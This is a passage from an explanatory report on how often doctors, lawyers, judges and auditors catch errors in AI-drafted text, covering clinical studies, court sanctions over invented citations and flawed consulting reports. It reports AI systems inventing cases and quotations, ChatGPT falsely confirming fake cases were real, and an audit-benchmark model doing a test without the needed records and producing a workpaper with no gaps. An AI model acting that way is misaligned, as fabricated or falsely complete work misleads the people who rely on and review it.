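In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors still said they trusted the tool's performance, and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use. Most of the drafts were fine, and Biro and colleagues suggest this made the doctors less vigilant.

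The sample of errors is a bigger weakness than the sample of doctors. With only four errors, a single easy one could have changed the average a lot. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote the replies themselves. Some of those doctors might have missed the blood clot too, but they would not have copied the outdated vaccine advice from a draft.

### Errors in signed notes and summaries

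Hospitals also use language models to write clinical notes. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 real hospital stays, each summarized once by a model and once by the patient's own doctors. Ten junior doctors were asked to improve the summaries without being told which ones the model had written. They spent ten minutes reading a patient's record and then had three minutes to edit each summary. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions.

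The senior doctors found the edited AI summaries more complete than the human ones, but they also found more confabulations (a medical term for hallucinations and similar errors) in them. They judged the human summary freer of confabulations in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI summary freer in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were slight, and many involved awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

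Errors survived editing, but the share that did is unknown because Small and colleagues did not report how many confabulations each draft contained at the start. Their system used models from 2023 that could not read a long record at once, so it had to summarise summaries, which often muddled the order of events. A newer model that reads the whole record should make fewer of these mistakes. The three-minute limit, however, may be realistic for a busy ward.

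Results were better in a South Korean emergency department. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six doctors write discharge notes for 50 past cases, first from scratch and then by editing drafts from a small model. The researchers found one confabulation in the 50 drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced doctor left it in.

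A detection rate of five out of six offers limited reassurance because it concerns a single error. The doctors had also written notes on the same patients by hand before they saw the drafts, with only an hour's break between the two sessions. They would have known these cases better than a doctor who sees only a draft, or than most doctors who have skimmed a patient's record.

Studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, come from real clinics, but they leave out the errors doctors missed, which matter most here. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for errors. A later review, *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reports that the doctors found omissions in 18% of the assessed notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error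 that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

Doctors assessed their own notes, so these figures include only the errors they noticed. If they caught five in six hallucinations, as the South Korean doctors did, the true share of notes with a hallucination would be about 14%. If they caught only a third, as in the message experiment, it would be about 35%. The observed 11.5% is consistent with either a fairly accurate scribe and careful reviewers or a poor scribe and careless ones. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* has the same limitation, because its safety evidence also comes from doctors' reports on their own notes.

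### A trial that found no sign of copying

A large trial in real clinics had more favourable results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients in two of the three groups answered PreA's questions on a phone before seeing the specialist, and one of these groups had help from staff. PreA then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialists spent about 15 seconds reading. For patients in the third group, the specialists saw only age and sex.

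Consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used PreA alone than when they had not used it. To find out whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, Tao and colleagues took 876 of the doctors' clinical notes and trained a program to tell those written after a PreA report from those written without one. The program did no better than chance. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments.

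Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption. It is good evidence that the reports did not change the notes in a general way, such as by making them longer or adding phrases the chatbot often uses. But it is much weaker evidence that doctors catch errors. If a doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis from PreA in one case out of 50, the note would contain an ordinary diagnosis written in the doctor's usual style, and the program would have little to detect.

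In the trial, the researchers also had doctors read the report on the patient's phone to prevent them from pasting text into their notes. A system that puts a draft directly into the record would not have this protection.

PreA's reports and the doctors' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 67% of cases. Disagreement was rare, at 3% to 6% for history, diagnosis and tests, and in the remaining cases the doctor had left that part of the note blank. So where a comparison was possible, doctors and PreA agreed more than 90% of the time. Without planted errors or an independent diagnosis for each patient, we can't tell whether PreA was usually right, doctors usually followed it, or both.

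### Rejecting correct advice

A doctor who distrusted everything a model wrote would never follow its mistakes, but would also lose the benefit of its correct answers. Rejecting a correct answer is harder to notice than following a wrong one, because the resulting harm looks like an ordinary human error.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a more accurate tool. Some may have rejected its correct answers, and others may have asked it poor questions or not consulted it when they needed help. A Medical Economics article on working with AI reports that highly trained experts, including doctors, are especially prone to override algorithms' advice, even after being told that the algorithms are more accurate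 than they are.

The table compares the two failures in the Madrid trial, assuming that the system's suggestion was correct in each consultation unless the researchers classed it as wrong.

| System's suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when hidden | Matched it when visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | +18 points |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | +16 points |

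In the raw numbers, seeing the suggestions made doctors agree with the system more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. They did better overall because the system was right more often than it was wrong. In 16 of the 89 consultations where they were shown a correct suggestion, doctors still put another diagnosis first, although some may have listed the correct one second or third.

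If this pattern held more widely, telling doctors to be more sceptical would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. To reduce both, doctors would need a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones, such as a test result, a further question to the patient or a reliable warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests such warnings and reports a gain.

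Editing can also make correct text worse. In the South Korean study, independent doctors rated the drafts' correctness at 4.45 on a five-point scale before editing and 4.38 after. Completeness fell from 4.34 to 4.23. Both differences are small, and editing made the notes more concise, so some of the lost detail may have been unnecessary. The edited notes still scored higher on both measures than notes doctors had written by hand.

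### Which kinds of error doctors notice

Errors of fact, omission and judgement need different kinds of checking. A doctor can find a false statement by comparing the text with the record or with their memory. To find an omission, they have to work out what the text should have contained. An error of judgement, such as a wrong diagnosis, may appear in a text that has all the patient's details right, so the doctor has to reason through the case independently.

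Published counts for individual errors only partly fit the expectation that doctors catch most errors of fact and miss more of the others.

| Error in the draft | Kind | Doctors who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A splint and dressing that nobody had applied | Fact | 5 of 6 |
| A typo in a medicine's name | Fact | At most 7 of 20 |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines | Fact | At most 7 of 20 |
| Signs of a blood clot not recognised as urgent | Judgement and omission | At most 7 of 20 |
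| Diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach virus | Judgement and omission | 5 of 20 |

Most doctors caught the invented splint, but most missed the other two factual errors. One plausible explanation is that the doctors in South Korea already knew the case and could see that the splint did not belong. The doctors reading messages did not know their fictitious patients, and to catch the errors they would have had to look up the current vaccine advice or read a familiar medicine's name letter by letter. If so, what a reviewer knows before reading the draft may matter more than whether the error is factual or a matter of judgement.

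The last two errors belong to both categories because a wrong assessment led the draft to leave out an urgent warning. They are also the most worrying, since the patient's message contained the signs of danger. A doctor could catch them without consulting another document, but had to think about the message before accepting the reply.

Evidence on pure omissions is thinner. Song and colleagues found six AI drafts that left out an item, then checked for it in the notes doctors had written themselves. The item was missing from 21 of 36 notes. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing items were unimportant, which may be right. But it also suggests that doctors would have missed many of these gaps in a draft, since they left the same items out of their own notes. Still, doctors in the AI scribe pilot found more notes with omissions than notes with hallucinations.

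### What the detection rates can support

Of these experiments, only the one on patient messages measured a detection rate across several different errors, which it estimated at about one-third. South Korea's rate of five in six is based on one error. The trials in Pakistan and Madrid measured how wrong advice affected diagnoses, not how often doctors noticed it was wrong. These results don't support a single figure for how many errors doctors catch, but they do show that it isn't safe to assume a qualified doctor will catch nearly all of them.

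Nearly all the evidence in which the errors are known comes from simulations, which could overstate or understate the share of errors doctors catch at work. Errors were common in the simulations, affecting 22% of the drafts in the message experiment and half of the second group's recommendations in Pakistan. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, doctors using a better model at work would catch a smaller share. But they would also have a real patient to question and examine, and more reason to be careful than someone messaging a fictional patient.

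A hospital could measure its own detection rate without planting errors. With patients' consent, it could record consultations and have independent doctors compare each recording with the AI's draft and the signed note. Draft errors that no longer appeared in the signed note would count as caught, and the rest as missed. If about 11.5% of drafts contained a hallucination, the hospital would need to check roughly 870 consultations to find 100 faulty drafts. Even then, if reviewers had corrected 70 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 60% to 79%.

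## What lawyers and courts catch and miss

A judge who finds an invented case in a filing often writes a decision explaining how it got there, so failures of review in law are unusually well documented. Unlike most of the medical experiments, these decisions concern work done for real clients. But they cover only errors caught after filing. Errors that lawyers remove beforehand or that nobody notices leave no public record.

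The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The lawyer who did the research used ChatGPT because his subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. The resulting filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's summary in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents. To check the cases, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether they were real, according to 정 (2026) in *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*. It answered that they were and that he could find them in Westlaw and Lexis, the main legal databases, but he did not look.

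When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, he and a colleague stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking the chatbot whether the cases were real was a poor check because a model that invents a case may well confirm it too. A legal database would have given him independent evidence.

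### Five signatures on one brief

*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent suit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, shows how a whole chain of reviewers can fail. The brief's main drafter had practised for more than 30 years. He used ChatGPT twice to find supporting cases, the second time asking it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour. He said he had meant to check the results but was caring for two dying relatives. He did not tell his colleagues that he had used AI, and four of them also signed the brief.

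| Lawyer | What he did with the brief | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Main drafter | Added ChatGPT's cases without checking them | $5,000 and removal from the case |
| Lead counsel | Did not read it | $3,000 |
| Senior lawyer at lead counsel's firm | Did not read it | $3,000 |
| Associate at the same firm | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | No fine |
| Local counsel in Kansas | Read it all but checked no citations | $1,000 |

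Four of the five reviewers left checking the citations to the fifth, the drafter, who didn't check them either. If each reviewer had had an independent 50% chance of catching an error, only about 3% of errors would have got past all five. Local counsel came closest to a real review. He had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, but he noticed nothing wrong in this one because the invented citations were complete and correctly formatted.

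Lead counsel's firm had banned the use of AI, but the ban did not apply to the drafter, who worked elsewhere. The court pointed out that a ban without training, enforcement or verification gave little assurance. It spared the associate a fine because his superiors had put him in "an untenable position", with no instruction to question a much more senior lawyer's work.

### Trusting a check that failed or never happened

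In August 2026, lawyers for a California homeowner told a Los Angeles court that they could not find some of the cases cited in State Farm's filings. One of the insurer's outside lawyers then confirmed that seven citations across eight filings "simply didn't exist", according to CalMatters. Brinsa writes in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that this lawyer had used Irys, a product built for legal work, and wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. Irys's current documentation describes citation checking as a separate function from case search. The lead trial lawyer said he had not known that she used AI, but accepted full responsibility.

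Lawyers can also cite an AI error without opening a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court in England. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on it "unsatisfactory".

In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a junior lawyer and a paralegal checked a brief's citations before it was filed, but errors still got through. The lawyer who signed the brief had used an AI tool to help draft and condense its arguments. He assigned the citation check to the other two and did not verify the cases himself. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics.

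The other side pointed out fabricated quotations five days later. The lawyer filed a correction the next day, but as the judge explains in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), it only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases. For example, the corrected brief still cited a decision for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries that the decision does not contain. Everybody knew by then which passages were wrong, so the errors remained because of poor judgement rather than a failure to detect them.

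A lawyer's own account of a review is also weak evidence that it took place. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a court order about a lawyer who said he had opened every case in Westlaw and compared each quotation word for word. The court thought his account made no sense, given how many misrepresentations his motion contained.

### What opponents and judges find

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for errors, since finding one damages the other side. They found the invented material in the New York, Kansas, Los Angeles and Delaware cases. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that they found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations in *Flycatcher*, a trademark case. Barago's *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (2026) describes courts ordering the offending side to pay for the time its opponent spent identifying fabrications.

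But opposing lawyers miss errors too. Bloomberg Law's *California Appeals Court Blasts Lawyer for AI-Generated Quotes* (2025) reports that nearly all the legal quotations in the opening brief in *Noland v. Land of the Free* were fabricated. The other side's lawyers apparently learned of this only when the court raised it, and the court refused to award them fees for that reason. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a judge noticed false citations in a motion and waited to see how the other side would respond. The other side flagged one nonexistent quotation. Business Insurance's *Billable hallucinations continue to plague courts* reports that both sides in a Mississippi contract dispute cited nonexistent cases, and the judge removed all four lawyers.

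Opponents also have no reason to point out errors that help them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to catch such mistakes.

Judges sometimes find invented cases because they take an argument seriously. In a 2025 case against State Farm, Judge Michael Wilner looked up authorities that had interested him and found that at least two did not exist. He wrote that he had almost included the material in an order, according to techyes' *Judge slams lawyers ai bogus research*. The two law firms behind the brief had to pay $31,000, and apparently neither had checked the research, according to Harrison Dupré's *If You Can't Pay the Fine, Don't Do the Crime*.

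Other judges did not catch the errors in time. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* notes that Senator Chuck Grassley called out two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. Each judge explained in a letter to him in October 2025 that a staff member had drafted the ruling with AI and that it had gone out before the usual review. An intern for Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had used ChatGPT for an opinion in a shareholder suit, which Neals withdrew after the company's lawyers pointed out quotations that were not in the cited cases. A law clerk for Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary order, which Wingate later replaced.

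An invented quotation in a ruling can do more harm than one in a brief. Later lawyers may cite the ruling, and a citation check will confirm that the ruling exists and contains the quotation. They would have to look up the older case that the ruling misquotes to discover the error.

### Why a cheap check fails and a misreading survives

CourtListener, a free service from the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a search page that shows whether a citation leads to a real case. Developers can check a whole brief at once against its collection of more than 18 million citations. Fake cases still reach courts because nobody runs the check, usually because they think a colleague or the software has already done it. An invented case may also support a lawyer's argument so well that the lawyer doesn't want to doubt it. The Kansas court described the false statements of law as "quite strong" and highly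 specific to the dispute.

Misreadings are much harder to catch, because a reviewer has to read the decision itself. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a misread case also passes a check in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for seeing whether a case is still good law, and that a quick skim may confirm that the case concerns a related area of law. Lawyers also stretch precedents without AI, and they can honestly disagree about how far a case supports an argument, so an opponent may treat a misreading as an ordinary bad argument and never mention AI.

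The Kansas order lists 11 groups of errors in the main brief. Looking up case names and citations would have exposed only two of them, a nonexistent case and a wrong citation. Comparing quotations with the opinions would have exposed another seven. The last two involved real cases, correctly cited, that did not support the point, so someone would have had to read the cases to find the problem.

### What the case counts can show

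Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks writes that most involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Some entries record only a warning rather than a punishment, and a few concern suspected AI use that nobody confirmed.

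The barrister Matthew Lee's British tracker grew from 76 entries on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 eight weeks later. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. The total includes suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that the figures do not show which group makes errors more often.

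Neither collection gives an error rate, and nor do the SRA's reports of potential misuse, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares 955 documented incidents with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or about one incident per 42,000 cases. The error rate for AI-assisted briefs could be far higher, because many of those cases had no AI-assisted filings, and in many others nobody may have checked the citations.

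The counts also overstate the share of errors that are easy to find. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* analyzed 342 cases from Charlotin's database and found that 91% included invented cases or citations. Suppose 1,000 briefs each contain an invented case, another 1,000 each contain a misreading of a real one, and courts identify half of the first group but only 5% of the second. A database would then list 500 invented cases and 50 misreadings, so invented cases would make up 91% of the entries even though the two errors were equally common.

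Recent figures suggest a decline. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. The latest counts will probably rise, though. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), so it had added 150 by 23 November. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, at least 33 of those 150 cases were decided before October.

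Errors may also be shifting to kinds that are harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which said in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. A fall in reported cases could therefore mean that lawyers are making fewer mistakes, that readers are missing more of them, or both.

### Experiments with law students

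Experiments can avoid this problem by examining all the work that people produce. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned law students to complete six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that uses retrieval), with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. Both tools generally made the students faster and improved their work. Students using o1-preview handed in some hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI handed in about as many as those working without AI.

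This result is encouraging for retrieval, and the trial compares AI-assisted work with unaided work, which court records cannot do. But the students did not answer to a court or client, and o1-preview is now an old model. The trial also doesn't show what share of errors the students caught, because it counted only the errors left in their finished work, not the ones they had found and removed.

To measure detection directly, researchers would have to give lawyers briefs with known errors, as Biro and colleagues did with doctors and patient messages. Researchers could use the 1,300 excerpts on which Liu and colleagues tested an AI citation checker. They could compare how often lawyers caught invented cases with how often they caught misreadings, and test whether lawyers caught a smaller share of errors when errors were rare.

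### What sanctions have changed

The fine in *Mata* was widely publicized, but the problem kept growing. Vaquill counts 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 through early October. Many more lawyers were using AI by then, so sanctions may still have prevented some errors. Entries declined later in 2026, but better tools, rather than sanctions, could explain that.

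The most severe penalties have become much harsher. The largest sum in Vaquill's count is about $110,000, including fee awards. In June 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. But the median amount is $3,000, less than the fine in *Mata*, and only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Most American entries involve people without lawyers, who are not subject to professional discipline. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state courts have not imposed big fines on them.

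Punishment has not always changed a lawyer's behaviour. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc*, a Pennsylvania judge fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2025 for citing cases that did not exist. In 2026, she ordered him to pay another $5,000 and take more training on AI and legal ethics.

Sanctions have had a clearer effect on firms' procedures. Langham (2026) reports that one firm began requiring a copy of the underlying opinion for every quotation after it had to withdraw AI-generated errors. Local counsel's firm in the Kansas case is drafting a rule requiring its lawyers to check every citation, even when another firm wrote the brief. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require that filings include verification that the authorities in them exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

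Courts have also given lawyers a reason to admit errors quickly. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In the Delaware patent case *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Choe-Groves records that a lawyer himself told the court about AI errors in a joint brief. Such admissions let a court correct the record sooner, but somebody has to notice the error first.

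## What reviewers in finance, audit and consulting catch and miss

Audit files and loan applications are confidential, so outsiders seldom learn which mistakes reviewers caught or missed. The firms may know little more. In June 2025, Britain's accountancy regulator warned that the Big Four accounting firms were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

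Direct evidence about human reviewers in finance is limited. The Australian government has released correspondence about a faulty Deloitte consulting report, and the correspondence shows who checked the text and what they overlooked. An audit benchmark from September 2026 measures how often models make mistakes and how many they correct when asked to review a file. Neither source gives a detection rate for auditors, analysts or loan officers.

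### How a misread figure becomes a recommendation

A wrong figure can look normal in a financial document. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives invented examples from banking. A model puts a company's second-quarter profit at $3.7 billion, then at $4.1 billion when someone rewords the question. It quotes a central bank's interest rate as 4.25% when the current rate is 5%. It also rightly rejects a mortgage application, but for exceeding a maximum ratio of 0.7 when the real maximum is 0.6. With that mistake, the model would wrongly accept a later applicant whose ratio was 0.65.

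Suppose a bank lends only to companies whose operating profit is at least three times their interest payments. An applicant's annual filing gives these figures, in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 300 | 320 |
| Operating costs | 258 | 254 |
| Operating profit | 42 | 66 |
| Interest | 20 | 20 |

The correct ratio for 2025 is 42/20, or 2.1, so the bank should refuse the loan. But the model that drafts the credit memo takes the operating profit from the 2024 column. It calculates 66/20, or 3.3, and recommends the loan.

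Repeating the calculation does not expose the mistake, because 66 divided by 20 is 3.3. In a tie-out, the reviewer would find it by tracing each figure back to the filing and checking that the line, period and unit match. A second reader who sees only the memo would probably miss it, since a ratio of 3.3 does not look odd.

Other mistakes require different checks. The model might copy 42 and 20 correctly but write the ratio as 3.1 instead of 2.1. Or the 2025 profit might really be $66 million, but the memo might omit that $30 million of it came from selling a building. Every figure in the memo would then match the filing, even though the company's ordinary business earned only 1.8 times its interest.

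| Mistake in the memo | Recalculation | Tie-out to the filing | Second reader with only the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 profit used for 2025 | Misses it | Catches it | Probably misses it |
| Right inputs, wrong ratio | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it only by redoing the sum |
| Sale of a building left out | Misses it | Misses it | Probably misses it |

To catch the last mistake, a reviewer would have to read the notes to the accounts and judge that the sale matters.

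### How accurate models are on audit work

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on work that audit firms usually give to junior staff. It used audit files for six fictional companies, with an average of 179 documents per company. The models had to complete 45 workpapers, which are spreadsheets where auditors record what they checked and concluded. Each workpaper had about ten graded points, and a model passed only if it got all of them right. The table shows four of the models.

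| Model | Graded points met | Workpapers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.0% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.9% | 27.5% |

Small error rates add up in workpapers, as they do in long answers. A model that independently got each of ten points right 95.8% of the time would get all ten right in only about 65% of workpapers.

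Each model attempted each of the 45 workpapers eight times. Opus 5.5, the best of the models, passed 20 of them on all eight attempts. On the other 25, it passed 89 of 200 attempts, slightly less than half. One successful attempt is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle that kind of workpaper reliably.

Auditors who examined the models' failures found recurring mistakes. Models added figures to a table without noticing that they did not belong in the column's total. When they could not find a detail in the most obvious document, they concluded that it was unavailable, although another file contained it. They also checked customers' payments against a report that the client had prepared, rather than against a bank statement.

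In another kind of failure, the files lacked information that a test required, and the model did the test anyway with whatever it had. One test concerned events after the end of the financial year, but the files contained no records from that period, so the model used transactions from the year itself. It should have written that it could not do the test. This is the same behavior as guessing a birthday, and a reviewer could easily overlook it because the finished workpaper has no gaps.

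Huang and colleagues also tested models as reviewers. They gave ten models 45 completed workpapers and told them to correct any errors without changing correct work. Thirteen of the workpapers passed before review, and 28 passed after Opus 5.5 reviewed them. The share of graded points that were wrong fell from 12.7% to 5.4%, a net reduction of about 57%. All ten models improved the average score, but some workpapers scored lower after a model's review. These results cover only models. Giving auditors the same test would show how often people miss errors and how often they spoil correct work.

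Real error rates could well be higher, because the fictional files were tidier than many real clients' records and a workpaper that passed could still contain errors outside the graded points. Several of the researchers worked for Modus Audit, an audit software company that supported the study and has an interest in AI-assisted auditing.

The models typically took 7 to 12 minutes to do work that auditors estimated would take them 2 to 12 hours, not counting review by a senior colleague. But the models' workpapers described the method at length and were less clear about what the evidence showed, so reviewers would spend some of the saved time working out what a workpaper meant.

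### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The government paid A$440,000, according to Newsday (2025). Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report on 4 July 2025.

In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that just before publication its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Even these editing tasks could introduce false details into a nearly finished text. Everyone on the team had taken training that stressed checking AI output against its sources. According to the letter, the team reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but not all.

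The client also looked at the footnotes before publication. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include an official's initial list of 12 problems, none of which concerned whether a cited work existed. Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers.

Chris Rudge, an outsider who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed an error that both sides had missed. Six footnotes cited a nonexistent book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. According to Paoli, Rudge said he knew at once that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". A reader without Rudge's knowledge could have discovered the error by checking a library catalogue, but would have needed a reason to check.

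Rudge alerted the media, and the Australian Financial Review questioned Deloitte on 22 August. Deloitte replied to the department the same day that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list. It offered a real chapter, co-written by Crawford, to replace the invented book. Readers can find that chapter, but the substitution doesn't show that anyone used it to write the report.

Five days later, the newspaper's journalist pointed out an error in the main text. The report quoted a federal judge and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, but the order had no such paragraphs, and the case citation led to an unrelated migration dispute. Deloitte already knew that something was wrong when it first re-checked the report, but it missed this false quotation, which anyone could have caught by opening the order.

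The department then checked the references one by one. The report cited a 2017 document from the national ombudsman under the wrong number in five footnotes. The department flagged the error in three of them and marked the reference as accurate in the other two. The mistake was trivial, but it shows that a line-by-line check can catch an error in one place and miss the same error in another.

The corrected report, published on 3 October, left out 14 of the original 141 references, according to 정. That is about 10%, but it is not an error rate, because Deloitte amended or replaced other faulty references instead of removing them. Another version replaced the October one in February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

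Letters in a separate release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that the department demanded back the final instalment of the fee. It also complained that Deloitte had not told it AI had caused the errors. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or about 22% of the fee. The Australian Greens' press release about a Senate hearing, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), says that the finance department had learned of the errors from the media. By December, officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

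In a letter of apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is hard to reconcile with its September letter, which described a review in line with the firm's training and policies. If the apology is more accurate, the case is weak evidence about how many errors a proper review would catch, but stronger evidence that training and a written policy do not ensure that a proper review happens.

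### Similar mistakes in later reports

Consulting reports besides the Australian one have had similar problems. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Deloitte health report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. A watchdog later said it could not investigate the firm's use of AI (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed* (Umesh, 2026) reports that KPMG withdrew a global report on AI because several of its case studies were inaccurate and had apparently come from AI hallucinations.

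In October 2026, the government of Western Australia asked for a quick refund of the A$166,000 it had paid Deloitte for a study on merging three universities. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths" with finding the errors that led the government to demand changes. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix, including a stated total of A$399 million for two costs that came to A$659 million. People also make mistakes in sums, so AI may not have produced that total, but a reviewer could have caught the error by adding the two costs.

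As with court filings, the public cases can't show how often consulting reports contain invented sources or how many of those sources reviewers remove before publication.

### What financial controls add, and where text escapes them

Finance has long used controls that do not depend on one careful reader. In a reconciliation, staff compare two records that different people produced, such as a company's cash ledger and its bank statement. An invented payment shows up as a difference, even if nobody suspected it. This works only if the records are independent. The models that checked customers' payments against the client's own report, for example, might have found no difference because both contained the same mistake.

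Separation of duties means the person who enters a transaction cannot also approve it. Its main purpose is to make fraud harder, but it also gives a second person a chance to notice mistakes. It adds little protection if the second person assumes the first has checked everything, as most of the lawyers who signed the Kansas brief did. Using one copy of a model to prepare a payment and another to approve it would also add little protection, since both might misread the invoice in the same way.

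Independent validation means that people who did not build a system test it. For example, a bank could have a separate team check 1,000 figures that a model extracted against the original filings. If the team found 20 errors, the bank could expect about 2% of the figures from similar filings to be wrong, an error rate that a reviewer could not learn from reading a single credit memo.

All these controls work best on numbers, because a set of accounts contains totals that must agree. Text has fewer parts that must agree. For example, a commentary might correctly state that sales fell by 6% but blame weak demand in Asia, when the company had lost a large customer at home. The 6% would match the accounts, but the accounts might not give the reason. If the commentary left out the lost customer, no figure in it would be wrong. To catch either problem, the reviewer would have to know the company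 well or ask somebody who does.

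## Whether better-designed review catches more errors

Some changes to the review process help reviewers catch more errors, but the gains measured in trials are modest. Defenders of human review can argue that better procedures would catch far more errors, because many of the reviewers who missed them were working in poor conditions. The doctors who edited hospital summaries had three minutes for each one, and four of the five lawyers who signed the Kansas brief left the citations to the fifth.

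### Answering before seeing the model's answer

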